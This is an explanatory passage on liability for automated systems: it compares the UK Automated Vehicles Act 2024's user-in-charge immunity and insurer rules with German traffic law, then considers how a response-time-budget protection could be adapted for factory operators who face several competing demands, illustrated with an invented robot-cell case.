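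Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" of an authorised car generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If the car issues a transition demand, a request to take control, this immunity lasts until the user does so or the transition period ends. The user then has a driver's responsibilities again. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to regulators for how the car behaves. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

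Victims can be compensated before the companies involved settle who was at fault. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victims of an accident caused by a car that was driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Workers' compensation already does much the same for injured employees.

German traffic law protects the driver less than the British rule does. A driver may turn away from the road while the automation drives, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either on request or when obvious circumstances require it. The duty to act without a request resembles SAE's example of the burst tyre. It leaves more for a court to decide afterwards than the British rule, which gives the user a clearer boundary.

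Factories could adopt the British principle that nobody should be punished for failing to act before a fair time budget has expired, but they would have to adapt the rule, because a car's user usually faces one demand at a time and an operator can face several. In the invented case, the budget was 60 seconds and the operator answered at 90. A direct copy of the rule would have ended the protection 30 seconds before the operator answered, even though the competing demands that caused the delay were the reason the operator deserved protection.

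A factory version would have to start timing the response when the call reached an operator free to deal with it. The company running the plant would be responsible for the time a call spent waiting, since it decides how many people are on duty. The system's manufacturer would have to state how long operators have to respond and design a fallback that was safe if nobody answered. Operators would lose their protection if they deliberately bypassed a safeguard or ignored an obvious danger.

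This could work for robot cells, which can usually stop and wait. The robot in the invented case would have stayed still after 60 seconds, and no one would have needed the immunity. It would be harder to apply to a reactor that has no safe state, or to a fault whose time budget nobody can calculate in advance. In those cases, the rule could still protect an operator from prosecution, but the plant company would need an automatic safeguard to protect everyone else.
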